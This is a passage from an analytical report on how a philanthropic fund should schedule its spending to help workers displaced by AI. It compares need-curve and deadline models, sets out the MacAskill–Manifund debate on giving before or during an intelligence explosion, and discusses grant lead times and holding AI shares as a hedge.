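A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers as well as places. It found that the hardest-hit areas had more than regained their lost jobs by 2019, but this took over a decade. Most of the new jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first US jobs. Many of these jobs were in relatively low-paid services such as shops, restaurants and schools. The share of residents with jobs still fell compared with other areas, because the number of residents also grew.

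The original factory workers' employment rate fell during the first decade and had mostly recovered by 2019, but many had moved into lower-paying industries. Most stayed in the same area as they aged. Autor and colleagues found that, on average, these workers remained in the labour market but did not regain all their lost earnings.

These results support Fan's emphasis on lasting low pay more than Levy Yeyati's emphasis on people who permanently give up looking for work. They are still evidence against the idea that need ends soon after job losses stop. A programme that ended when local job numbers recovered would have ended before many of the original workers had recovered their earnings.

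Young people may also do much of the adjusting to AI. *Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations* examines recent technologies that increased demand for cognitive skills in developed economies. Many young people moved into jobs that used these skills, but few older people did. The paper concludes that such transitions take many generations, and that early data make their long-run effects look worse than they are. This is encouraging for the economy as a whole, but does little to help a worker who loses a job at 50.

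Factory job losses are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI, because the office jobs exposed to AI are less concentrated in particular towns than factory jobs were. Displaced office workers might therefore have more employers nearby, unless AI reduced demand for office work everywhere at once.

### Two cases without a peak

#### Slow adoption

If AI spread over several decades, as electricity did, people might never lose jobs faster than the economy could absorb them. This is the 20-year case in the backlog example. Some people would still need help, because finding a job takes time even in a healthy labour market. If each of the 600,000 people displaced every year needed six months to find work, about 300,000 would be looking at any time. That number would stay roughly the same for 20 years, so there would be no peak for a funder to wait for.

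The evidence up to 2025 was consistent with this case. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found gradual uptake and modest effects on employment, though these findings would also fit a fast transition that had not yet begun.

Job losses that are slow on average can still peak for a short time. Suppose half of the 12 million losses happened in three of the 20 years. During those three years, 2 million people a year would lose their jobs, twice the economy's capacity, and the backlog would reach 3 million. If the other losses were spread evenly over the remaining 17 years, the backlog would take between four and five years to clear. A funder should therefore compare capacity with job losses in the worst few years, separately for groups of workers who cannot easily take each other's jobs.

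#### A lasting loss of demand for labour

In the other case, need rises and never falls, because AI can do most of the new jobs too. In the backlog example, 8 million people are waiting at the end of year 4. If capacity then fell from 1 million a year to 100,000, clearing the backlog would take another 80 years.

Retirement would not solve the problem, because young people looking for their first jobs would face the same shortage. People with jobs could also be in need, if they kept those jobs only by accepting wages too low to live on.

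Philanthropy could not replace lost wages on this scale for long. Paying $30,000 a year to each of 8 million people would cost $240 billion a year. At the early December share price, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth roughly $102 billion, enough to cover about five months of these payments.

Governments could replace lost wages with regular, tax-funded payments to households. The need left for funders to meet would fall once those payments began, even if no jobs came back. If a government introduced adequate income support in year 7, the years before that would be a window of peak need. When that window ended would depend on legislation, which forecasts of AI capability and surveys of AI adoption can't predict.

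## Turning an expected length into a spending schedule

A spending schedule divides an endowment among the years in which a funder could make grants. It requires a rule for dividing the money and a need curve, which shows how need changes over time, based on estimates of job losses and of how long displaced workers need help. Most existing models of how donors should respond to AI have no need curve and instead treat advanced AI as a deadline, after which money has little or no use.

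### Models that treat advanced AI as a deadline

#### An unknown date

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how much of the money in his donor-advised fund to give away each year. He assumes that the money stops mattering after the "singularity", when AI transforms the world. The effects of early donations can compound, while later donations benefit from better information. Dickens isn't sure which matters more, so he aims to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

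If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% of the starting amount each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the money. That comes to 15% of the starting amount a year for five years and then, if the singularity has not happened, 5% a year for another five.

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* also covers a full range of possible dates, with a median of seven years. The best donation rate then starts at around 20% a year and declines. Dickens suggests redoing the calculation before each donation, because every year without a singularity changes the likely date. The model leaves out investment returns and the possibility that AI changes the world gradually.

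#### Preventing a catastrophe

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model for funders who want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive safely. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The funder in the model buys AI safety research and influence over AI developers. Both increase "preparedness", which raises the chance of a good outcome slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance of a good outcome across all possible arrival dates.

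The table gives the average share of the endowment that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of a good outcome | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for more spending when AGI is close and less when it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder with decades to prepare can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years has to buy what preparedness it can.

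Cook and Corlouer's inputs also favour early spending, because they assume that influence over developers loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The best schedule was generally only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment growth.

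#### Money that keeps its value

Dickens (2021), *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, reached much lower figures with an earlier model. In that model, a funder pays for safety research before AGI arrives. Everyone dies if there has been too little research by then; otherwise, the funder can spend whatever is left on other good things.

With a median AGI date around 2050, the funder's spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still has not arrived. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first fifty years. The rate stays at or below 5% in all three cases.

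#### Why the results differ

| Model | Median date of advanced AI | Use of money afterwards | Early spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 10 years away | Still does good if AI is safe | 5% |
| Cook and Corlouer, 2022 | 8 years away | None counted | 25–35% |
| Dickens, 2026 | 7 years away | None | About 20% |

Most of this gap probably comes from how the models value leftover money, since it is too wide to be explained by small differences in the median date. Dickens tested this in 2021 with a draft that gave leftover money no value, and the funder then spent a much larger share each decade, in some conditions everything at once. The 2026 model is also designed to spread donations evenly, while the other two are designed to bring about a safe outcome.

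Cook has also modelled donors who fund global health or animal welfare. He separates "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, which help only in the year they take place, from "slow" ones, such as education, which keep helping for years. If AGI would wipe out the later benefits, a donor who expects it soon should move some money from slow interventions to fast ones. In one of his examples, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Cook built the model for illustration, but the distinction also applies to aid for people who have just lost their jobs. Cash is mostly a fast intervention, and a two-year retraining course is a slow one.

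### Why hardship needs a different model

A spending deadline makes sense for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe. Safety researchers have to finish their work before anyone builds a dangerous system, and money left over afterwards cannot pay for a second attempt. Displaced workers, by contrast, need help mostly after the transition has begun.

In a 2025 forum discussion, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist writing as ScienceMon reasoned that superintelligence would either kill everyone or leave nobody in much need of help, so it made sense to give aggressively now. Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes in between. For example, AI could displace almost all human labour, leaving billions of people out of work with little savings, while returns on capital rose. Maresca argued that a donor who had saved could then help more people.

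Cook disagreed with Maresca. He thought the most likely result of AGI was that humans would die out or lose control, and that even a good outcome might be so strange that private capital would have no clear use.

Maresca and Cook describe different futures, and a fund for displaced workers can serve its purpose only in futures like Maresca's. The fund should therefore plan for those futures, but give later years somewhat less weight because Cook may be right. How much less depends on the rest of the schedule.

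### The earmark rule

Let n(t) be the need in year t and x(t) the grants a funder makes in that year, with t = 0 for the first year. If everyone in need gets an equal share, each unit of need receives x(t) ÷ n(t). Suppose the good this does rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling of the amount does the same extra good. The funder then wants to make this total as large as possible:

sum over all years of n(t) × log(x(t) ÷ n(t))

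The limit is the endowment, W, plus its returns. An earmark is the part of today's endowment set aside, with its future returns, for one year's grants. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, do their accounting in the same way: at a return of r, a funder has to set aside only one dollar now to make 1 + r dollars of grants next year. If e(t) is the earmark for year t, then:

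x(t) = e(t) × (1 + r)^t

The earmarks have to add up to W. Putting this expression into the logarithm splits it into three parts:

log(x(t) ÷ n(t)) = log e(t) + t × log(1 + r) − log n(t)

The funder controls only the first part. The second part, which contains the return, adds the same amount to the total under every schedule, so it doesn't affect which schedule is best.

What remains is to maximise the sum of n(t) × log e(t). One more dollar in the earmark for year t does n(t) ÷ e(t) worth of extra good. If that figure were higher in one year than in another, the funder could do better by moving a dollar to the year where it was higher. In the best schedule, it is therefore the same in every year, which means that:

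e(t) = W × n(t) ÷ N

N is the total need across all years. If a tenth of that need falls in 2034, a tenth of today's endowment is allocated to spending in that year.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, need is 1 this year and 3 next year, and there are no later years. The fund earmarks $25 million for this year and $75 million for next year. Next year's grants are $82.5 million with a 10% return and $112.5 million with a 50% return. The earmarks are the same in both cases because a return of r has two effects that cancel out. Each dollar saved for next year becomes 1 + r dollars, but grants per unit of need also become 1 + r times as large, which reduces the good each dollar does by the same factor.

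The rule holds even when nobody can predict the returns, provided they do not depend on the schedule. Very high returns on AI shares still affect whether to spend before or during the transition. The rule also works for a funder that cannot meet all the need, because it uses only each year's share of the total. A funder that expects a new income-support programme, or larger grants from other donors, should lower its need figures from the time that support begins.

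### An illustration over 40 years

Suppose a funder plans for 40 years. Normal need is 1 unit a year, or 40 in total, and the transition adds another 20. The funder compares three ways the extra need could arrive with a case where the same total is spread evenly over all 40 years. The table shows rounded shares of today's endowment.

| | 5-year window starting now | 20-year window starting now | 5-year window starting in year 11 | Level need |
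|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need per year in the window | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 throughout |
| Earmark for years 1–5 | 42% | 17% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Earmark for years 6–10 | 8% | 17% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Earmark for years 11–15 | 8% | 17% | 42% | 12.5% |
| Earmark for years 16–20 | 8% | 17% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Earmark for years 21–40 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Years 1–5 contain 25 of the 60 units of need (42%) in the first case, 10 in the second, and 5 in the third. In the third case, the funder should therefore spend less in the first five years than it would if need were level.

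The duration of the extra need determines how concentrated the spending should be, and its arrival date determines when that spending happens. A five-year window of extra need should get 42% of the endowment whether it opens now or in year 11. If the same extra need is spread over 20 years, no five-year period should get more than 17%. A funder needs some estimate of both duration and arrival date before drawing up a schedule.

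If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which has roughly $102 billion, existed only to meet this kind of need, it would set aside about $42 billion for the first five years under the short window starting now (about $8.5 billion a year), $17 billion under the 20-year window (about $3.4 billion a year) and $8.5 billion under the later short window (about $1.7 billion a year), before returns.

#### Yearly payout rates

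Foundations often express spending as a share of their remaining assets. Under the earmark rule, that share is this year's need divided by the total need from this year onwards.

| | 5-year window starting now | 20-year window starting now | 5-year window starting in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Last year of the window | 12.5% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Year after the window | 2.9% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

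Even a sharp peak in need that starts immediately calls for a first-year payout of only 8.3%, because the fund must still cover 35 years of normal need afterwards. Cook and Corlouer found a much higher payout, 25–35%, for a deadline eight years away.

A funder can have a high payout rate without expecting an AI peak. Berger and Favaloro, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), planned for donors who wanted to spend nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes. Their simulation, which had no AI deadline, suggested spending roughly 8–10% of the remaining assets each year on work such as the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At that rate, a fund would spend 34–41% of its endowment in the first five years, almost as much as the funder facing a short window now.

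#### How much normal need to include

The result depends heavily on how much normal need the fund is also meant to cover. A fund set up only to help people displaced by AI would have a normal need of zero. It would spend all its money in the first five years if the window were five years long, and a quarter of it if the window were 20 years long.

If normal need were 4 units a year instead of 1, the total would be 180 units. The short window starting now would get 22% of the endowment, and the first five years of the 20-year window would get 14%, close to the 12.5% they would get if need were level. A foundation with broad purposes therefore gains less from accurately estimating the transition's length than a fund only for displaced workers does.

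Shortening the planning period from 40 years to 20, with a normal need of 1, would also raise the share of the endowment spent in a short window starting now, to 62.5%. Someone who has promised to give everything away within two decades should therefore spend a larger share early than a permanent institution, even if both expect the same transition.

### Spending after the job losses end

Real need would rise and fall over several years. In the backlog example, job losses stop after four years, but if the economy can absorb only 1 million people a year, the backlog does not clear until the end of year 12. Suppose a fund exists only to help the people in this backlog, and each person-year of waiting counts as one unit of need.

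Of the 48 million person-years of waiting, 16 million fall in the first four years. The fund should therefore spend a third of its endowment while the job losses are happening and two-thirds after they stop. For a backlog of this shape, there is a simple formula:

share to spend during the displacement window = length of the window ÷ years until the backlog clears

| People the economy can absorb per year | Backlog clears | Share for the first four years | Share for later years |
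|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | End of year 6 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 million | End of year 12 | 33% | 67% |
| 500,000 | End of year 24 | 17% | 83% |

The job losses are equally fast in all three rows. A funder that emptied its endowment in four years, to match the displacement window, would make the wrong choice in every row. Its error would be smallest where people found new work quickly and needed the least help.

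### Allowing for a possible deadline

The earmark rule can account for the chance that money becomes useless. The funder multiplies each year's need by the probability that grants will still do good that year, then works out the shares as before.

If the five-year window starts in year 11 and there is a 30% chance that superintelligence makes private money useless from that year on, the weight of the years after year 10 shrinks from 50 units to 35. Years 1–10 keep their full weight of 10 units, so the total is 45. The earmark for the first five years rises from 8% to 11%, and the earmark for the window falls from 42% to 39%. At a 50% chance, the earmarks are 14% and 36%.

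A funder who thinks Cook is as likely to be right as wrong should still keep more than a third of its endowment for a window ten years away. That money is wasted if the deadline comes, but most of the people the fund is meant to help would need the money only if the deadline does not come.

Dickens's example fits the same method. Need is level for ten years, and there is an even chance that money is useless in the second five. The rule weights each of the first five years at 1 and each of the last five at 0.5, which gives spending of 13.3% a year and then 6.7%, close to his 15% and 5%. The deadline models and the need-curve model therefore differ mainly in whether need rises after AI arrives or disappears along with the use of money.

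### Changing the assumptions

#### How quickly returns to grants diminish

The logarithm is a common choice. Open Philanthropy used one to value increases in income, so that a 10% rise counts the same for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $50,000. Research funding offers another argument for it. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt recalls an earlier result that the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If nobody knows whether a problem will take $1 million or $100 million to solve, each doubling of the budget adds a similar chance of success.

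Returns diminish more slowly for other kinds of grant. Berger and Favaloro compare a charity that distributes bednets with one that researches malaria treatments. In their hypothetical figures, the next $10 million for bednets does about 90% as much good as the first, because the charity can expand to another area. The next $10 million for research does only a quarter as much, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, likewise expect roughly logarithmic returns from research and advocacy, and expect returns to diminish more slowly when delivering health programmes at scale.

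Economists use a number, η, to describe how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending grows. Each doubling of spending multiplies that value by 2^−η, so it halves when η = 1, the logarithmic case. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's recommendations, which means the value falls by only 23% with each doubling.

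The same post connects η to the supply of things to fund. Suppose a funder pays for the best opportunities first and then gradually lowers its standard. If halving the standard doubles the total it can spend, returns are logarithmic. At η = 0.375, halving the standard would increase that total more than sixfold.

Returns on cash for displaced workers are probably nearer the flat end. These workers usually have some other income, which log(x ÷ n) leaves out. If wellbeing depends on the logarithm of total income, a second $1,000 grant to someone living on $20,000 a year is worth about 95% as much as the first. Job coaching and legal advice depend on finding skilled staff, so their returns may fall faster.

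#### Counting later need for less

Some funders also have reason to discount, or give less weight to, later need. Cook and Corlouer use a discount rate of 2% a year, mostly to account for other disasters that could make the funder's work pointless. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* adds that a government could seize the money, or the people in charge of it could stop caring about its original purpose. It cites a very tentative estimate of 0.5% a year for these two risks combined at institutions designed to last. It also finds that roughly 10% of individual donors drift away from their commitments each year, though the rate may be lower among the wealthy.

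That difference matters for the pledges by Anthropic's founders, which are revocable. A donor who worries about changing their mind does not have to rush the money to its final recipients. They can move it now into an institution with a fixed purpose, which can then follow the spending schedule.

With a discount rate of δ, the earmarks follow this general formula:

e(t) is proportional to n(t) × ((1 + r)^(1 − η) ÷ (1 + δ))^(t ÷ η)

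When η = 1 and δ = 0, the second part equals 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the share for the first five years, given a return of 5% a year after inflation.

| Need curve | Simple rule | Returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.375) | Later need discounted by 2% a year | Same grant per unit of need in every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
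| 5-year window starting now | 42% | 9% | 51% | 63% |
| 20-year window starting now | 17% | 3% | 22% | 29% |
| 5-year window starting in year 11 | 8% | 2% | 11% | 16% |
| Level need | 12.5% | 2% | 17% | 25% |

The percentages vary widely across the columns, but early spending is always highest for the short window starting now and lowest for the short window starting in year 11. In the second column, the unrounded figures are 2.0% for level need and 1.7% for the later window.

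If returns diminish slowly, investing looks very attractive. A dollar left to grow at 5% becomes almost seven dollars in 39 years. With η = 0.375, even if grants per unit of need were also almost seven times as large by then, each of those dollars would do about half as much good as a dollar today. Together they would do more than three times as much good as spending the original dollar now. In that case, the funder should spend only 9% of its endowment in the years when need is five times normal. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) also argues, by a different route, that donors who value the future as much as the present should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, partly because less patient donors are already funding present needs.

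Few people who set up a fund for displaced workers would accept the second column, and they would have good reason. It counts helping a worker in crisis in 2028 as a poor use of money because someone in 2066 could receive more. The simple rule also favors later recipients, though less strongly. With a $60 billion endowment and a 5% return, it provides $5 billion in the first year of the short window starting now and $6.7 billion in year 40, when the need is a fifth as large.

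The last column suits a funder who wants to give each person in need the same real amount, whenever they need it. It sets aside less of today's money for later years because investment returns will make up the difference. The funder helps fewer people per dollar than it could by waiting, but it doesn't give today's displaced workers smaller grants in order to give later ones more.

Discounting and slower diminishing returns have opposite effects, which can cancel out. With η = 0.375 and a 5% return, a discount rate of about 3.1% brings back the simple rule. The simple rule is therefore a sensible starting point for a funder who thinks both adjustments apply but can't estimate either well.

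#### Need that never falls

If AI permanently lowered what people could earn, total need would have no limit, so the simple rule would have no finite total to divide by. The funder would then have to choose an end date or a discount rate. With a fixed period of 40 years and permanent need that starts immediately, spending would be level, with 2.5% of the endowment earmarked for each year.

With no end date, *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula based on work by the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. The share of the remaining endowment to spend each year is:

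(rη − r + δ) ÷ η

For logarithmic returns, η = 1 and the share is δ, so a funder with a 2% discount rate would spend about 2% of its assets a year indefinitely. At η = 0.375 and a 5% return, the formula gives a negative number unless the discount rate is above about 3.1%. Below that rate, the funder would always do better by waiting another year and would never help anyone, which is a good reason to set an end date.

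## Deciding whether to spend before the transition or during it

Funders who expect a short transition still disagree about when to give. William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks large donors should do most of their giving during the intelligence explosion. Manifund, a nonprofit that raises and distributes money for charitable projects, thinks these donors should give away 30–50% of their budgets before 2030.

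The two sides focus mainly on preventing catastrophe and improving the long-run future. Some of their arguments apply well to a fund for displaced workers, and others hardly apply.

### The dispute between MacAskill and Manifund

#### The case for waiting

MacAskill explained his view to Tom Davidson, a colleague at the research group Forethought, in a podcast episode released in July 2026. The summary in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* describes the episode as an informal conversation about early-stage research.

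MacAskill expects very large returns on AI investments, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original stake, and thinks the market has not priced this in. He also expects later grants to achieve more per dollar, because charities find it hard to grow when they have to hire people, and AI that could do those people's work would remove this limit. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions could then find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while. He also argues that donors don't have to spend everything before general AI arrives.

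MacAskill and Davidson discussed objections to waiting, including that new money could crowd out the donors who waited and that people who save for a long time may stop caring about their original goals. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the argument could fail if philanthropy can only grow through step-by-step, real-world experience, which more AI thinking could not speed up.

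MacAskill's draft on the subject appears to be unpublished. At the end of November 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no article on when to give, and its newest entry was from June. He returned to the topic in October, in a conversation with Mia Taylor about spending on AI labour during the intelligence explosion and handing decisions about giving over to others (Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026)).

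#### The case for giving sooner

Manifund saw the draft and published a reply in August. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill would have a large donor give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. A donor with $100 billion would then give $5 billion in about three years, compared with $30–50 billion at Manifund's rate.

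Carol N argues that many future donors already hold AI shares. If those shares rise sharply, charities will have plenty of money, and one more donor's grants will matter less. New organisations also need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice at giving. Finally, she thinks donors should spend while people still have power over what happens. Waiting until AI is much more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve its own safety problems sounds to her like letting AI take over.

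The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill favours spending now on anything that would help donors give more, faster and more effectively later, and Carol N thinks ordinary grants often do this already by helping new organisations get started. They do disagree about how much donors could usefully spend today. MacAskill puts this at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N points to the $20 billion she expects the 2026 US elections to cost, although US charities are not allowed to support candidates.

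They also have different priorities. In a comment on her post, Carol N explains that MacAskill cares more about reaching one of the best futures than about preventing extinction, because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom another commenter quotes, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks that by the time the savings are spent, people will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of money available. Neither argument settles how to help someone who loses a job in 2030 and who may need money even if humanity is "winning".

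### Testing the arguments for economic relief

#### Higher investment returns

A hundredfold return would be hard to achieve with the largest AI companies. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At the early December price of about $120, it was worth about $2.2 trillion. A hundredfold rise from there would take it to $220 trillion, well above the world's current yearly output, so the economy would have to grow enormously too. A tenfold rise is easier to imagine, but a commenter on Manifund's post objects that nobody can treat such gains as known in advance.

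Even a tenfold return does not by itself justify waiting to help displaced workers, because the earmark rule gives each year the same share whatever the returns. But that rule treats the fund as the only source of help. For a fund that is small compared with everyone else's spending, a different comparison is useful:

value of a dollar saved ÷ value of a dollar spent now = investment return × growth in need ÷ growth in total help

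Each term on the right is a multiple, so an investment that triples has a return of 3. The formula assumes logarithmic returns, as the earmark rule does. A result above 1 favours saving.

#### Money from other donors

In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, other donors will be giving about $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. Total giving will have grown about 500-fold, so the formula gives 10 × growth in need ÷ 500. Saving is better only if need grows more than 50-fold.

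The figures could be very different for displaced workers. Suppose a fund's investments triple, need grows sixfold, and total help, including government programmes, grows fourfold. Each dollar saved would then do 4.5 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If more donors joined in and total help grew 30-fold instead, each dollar saved would do only 0.6 times as much good.

Crowding is a serious concern in a small field such as AI safety, where a few large donors could soon fund most of the good projects, but it is less serious for income support. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says donors connected with Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly give about $40 billion a year. Even if all of it went to cash payments, it would cover only a sixth of the $240 billion a year needed in the backlog example.

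They may also give much less. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, told Berger that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. That would be $4–6 billion a year on the $400 billion that Berger attributes to these donors. But Reich also thinks people who expect an age of abundance might spend much faster than earlier donors. A funder therefore can't count on other donors to meet the need later, but should find out what they are planning.

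The worst crowding would probably be in services that need skilled staff. If ten foundations all expanded job coaching in 2030, they would compete for the same coaches. Early grants to train more coaches would help all ten.

#### Cheaper AI labour

Waiting for better AI would help some kinds of relief much more than others. Suppose job coaching costs $2,000 per worker, of which $1,600 pays for staff. If AI cut the staff cost by 90%, the total would fall to $560, and the same budget would reach more than three times as many people. But if a programme spends $1,000 on administration to deliver each $10,000 cash grant, cutting the administration cost by 90% would let it help only 9% more people.

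Lower prices could let cash payments buy more, but rent and food may not fall in price as fast as legal or financial advice. MacAskill's argument about AI labour is therefore a good reason to delay large spending on advice and case management, but not to delay cash payments to people who need them.

MacAskill also worries that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Paying for displaced workers to get such advice could become a worthwhile form of relief that isn't possible today.

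#### Lessons from early grants

A funder can learn from early grants which programmes work. Suppose it takes six months to set up a programme and another year to see whether participants find jobs. A funder that started at the beginning of 2027 could complete two rounds before 2030 and change the programme after each one. A funder that started in 2030 would get its first results in the middle of 2031, more than a third of the way through a four-year window that opened in 2030.

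AI has not yet displaced many workers, so early trials would have to include people who lost their jobs for other reasons, such as a factory closure. These trials would be an imperfect guide to an AI transition, because those workers could still look for office jobs that AI might later take. But the trials could test, for example, whether payments arrive on time or whether people prefer cash to training.

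This is a strong argument for giving some of the fund early, but not for giving 30–50% of it early. A trial that gives 5,000 people $20,000 each costs $100 million, or 0.1% of a $100 billion fund. Twenty such trials would cost 2% of the fund.

#### Influence over public policy

Carol N's worry about lost influence matters for relief mainly because of politics. Displaced workers can use a cash grant whether or not people still direct AI research. But lasting income support requires legislation, and workers may have less bargaining power once employers need fewer of them. Grants for policy research and for organisations that represent workers might therefore achieve more before the transition.

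Public pressure could also grow as people lose their jobs, which would make legislation easier to pass during the transition. Jackson Wagner describes a similar trade-off in ScienceMon's 2025 forum thread. He expects donors to have more money and a clearer idea of what matters during the transition, but he also expects others to be paying attention by then, so each donor may make less difference. A policy funder could prepare proposals early and save most of its campaign budget until legislators are ready to act.

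#### How much to spend by 2030

For relief, the choice between 5% and 30–50% depends mostly on when need rises. In the earlier 40-year illustration, a broad fund should spend 5% of its endowment in 2027–29 if the five-year window opens in 2030 or later, and 25% if the window opens at the start of 2027. Grants for preparation would be in addition to these amounts.

MacAskill's 5% is therefore about right for a broad fund that expects the window to open in 2030, though not for the reasons he gives. Manifund's 30–50% would suit a fund that helps only displaced workers and expects many of them to need help before 2030.

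### Grants with long lead times

A grant's lead time is the time between the decision to fund it and the first help it provides. If the lead time is longer than the peak-need window, a funder that waits for the window to open will miss it completely.

The table assumes that the window runs from the start of 2030 to the end of 2033. The lead times are illustrative.

| Grant | Lead time | Latest start to be ready for 2030 | Result of starting in 2030 |
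|---|---|---|---|
| Cash through an existing payment system | 6 months | Mid-2029 | Misses the first six months |
| Cash through a new payment system | 2 years | Start of 2028 | Misses half the window |
| New training centres with courses and staff | 3 years | Start of 2027 | Misses three of the four years |
| A trial of wage insurance, followed by legislation | 6 years | Start of 2024 | Ready two years after the window closes |

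Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. It could still be useful after 2033, since displaced workers' earnings can stay low for many years. But a funder who expects the window to open in 2030 is too late to begin a six-year project, and would do better to expand an existing trial or programme.

AI can shorten some of these lead times. It could write a training course in a day or design a payment system in a week, but finding out whether people still have jobs a year after a course ends would take at least a year, and AI can't make a legislature meet sooner. In the comments on Carol N's post, Denkenberger gives similar examples from disaster preparation, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories.

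Programmes that depend on government have the longest lead times. Reich argues that even the richest donor can't provide a service to everyone forever, so a successful programme has to expand through the market or, more likely, the state. On his account, philanthropy pays for the experiment, and the public then decides through its representatives whether to adopt it. That decision has to wait until the experiment has produced results.

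Preparation can cost little compared with the relief that follows. A $100 billion fund that spent $500 million on each of four payment or training systems would use 2% of its endowment, and could then spend far more through them once people began to lose their jobs. Berger likewise thinks donors who already have cash can fill gaps now and help build organisations able to handle the money that arrives later.

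### AI shares as a hedge

A fund could hold AI shares as a hedge, which is an investment that gains value when something the investor fears happens. If AI replaces workers quickly, AI companies may earn much larger profits and their shares could rise, giving the fund more money when more people need help. If employers adopt AI slowly, the shares may fall, but fewer people will need help in any one year.

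The table compares a $100 billion fund that holds only AI shares with one that holds a broad mix of other shares. Each fund spends everything at the peak of need. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Fast transition | Slow transition | AI crash with high unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of need | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Value of AI shares | $500bn | $80bn | $30bn |
| Value of other shares | $130bn | $130bn | $90bn |
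| Help per unit, AI shares only | $50bn | $40bn | $5bn |
| Help per unit, other shares only | $13bn | $65bn | $15bn |
| Help per unit, half of each | $31.5bn | $52.5bn | $10bn |

AI shares provide similar amounts of help per unit in the fast and slow transitions, while other shares provide five times as much in the slow transition as in the fast one. But a fund that holds only AI shares can provide the least help in a crash. Compared with that fund, the mixed fund can provide over a third less help in a fast transition but twice as much in a crash.

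Carol N's point about other donors also applies here. If they all hold AI shares, a crash will hit them at the same time, and a fund with other investments will be one of the few that can still make large grants. If AI shares were the only source of money for relief and returns were again logarithmic, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good in the crash as in the fast transition. A donor whose money is separate from the AI industry may therefore have good reason to keep it that way.

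#### When need rises and shares fall

AI shares would fail as a hedge if people lost their jobs but AI companies did not make large profits. Competition among AI companies could cause this. If many of them offered equally capable models, employers could replace workers cheaply, and most of the benefit would go to employers and their customers.

A recession could also reduce profits and employment together. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors were already wary of the debt and spending behind new data centres when Anthropic listed its shares, and that the company lost $42 billion in 2025. If lenders stopped financing data centres, AI shares could crash and construction workers could lose their jobs, while office employers kept replacing staff with the models they already had.

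Governments could also limit AI companies' profits. A tax on AI to pay for income support would lower their share prices but also meet some of the need. A limit on new models might lower share prices without bringing back any jobs.

The hedge may also fail if the share price already reflects investors' expectations of a fast transition, because the shares may not rise when it happens. MacAskill's argument for waiting relies on investors having underestimated the change, and a funder should be careful about betting its whole endowment on that.

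#### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The table shows how the value of the 846.8 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund changed with the price.

| Date | Share price | Value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (offer price) | $83.00 | $70.3bn |
| November 19 (close) | $97.17 | $82.3bn |
| November 20 (close) | $88.91 | $75.3bn |
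| November 23 (close) | $87.64 | $74.2bn |
| Later that week (lowest price) | $73.85 | $62.5bn |
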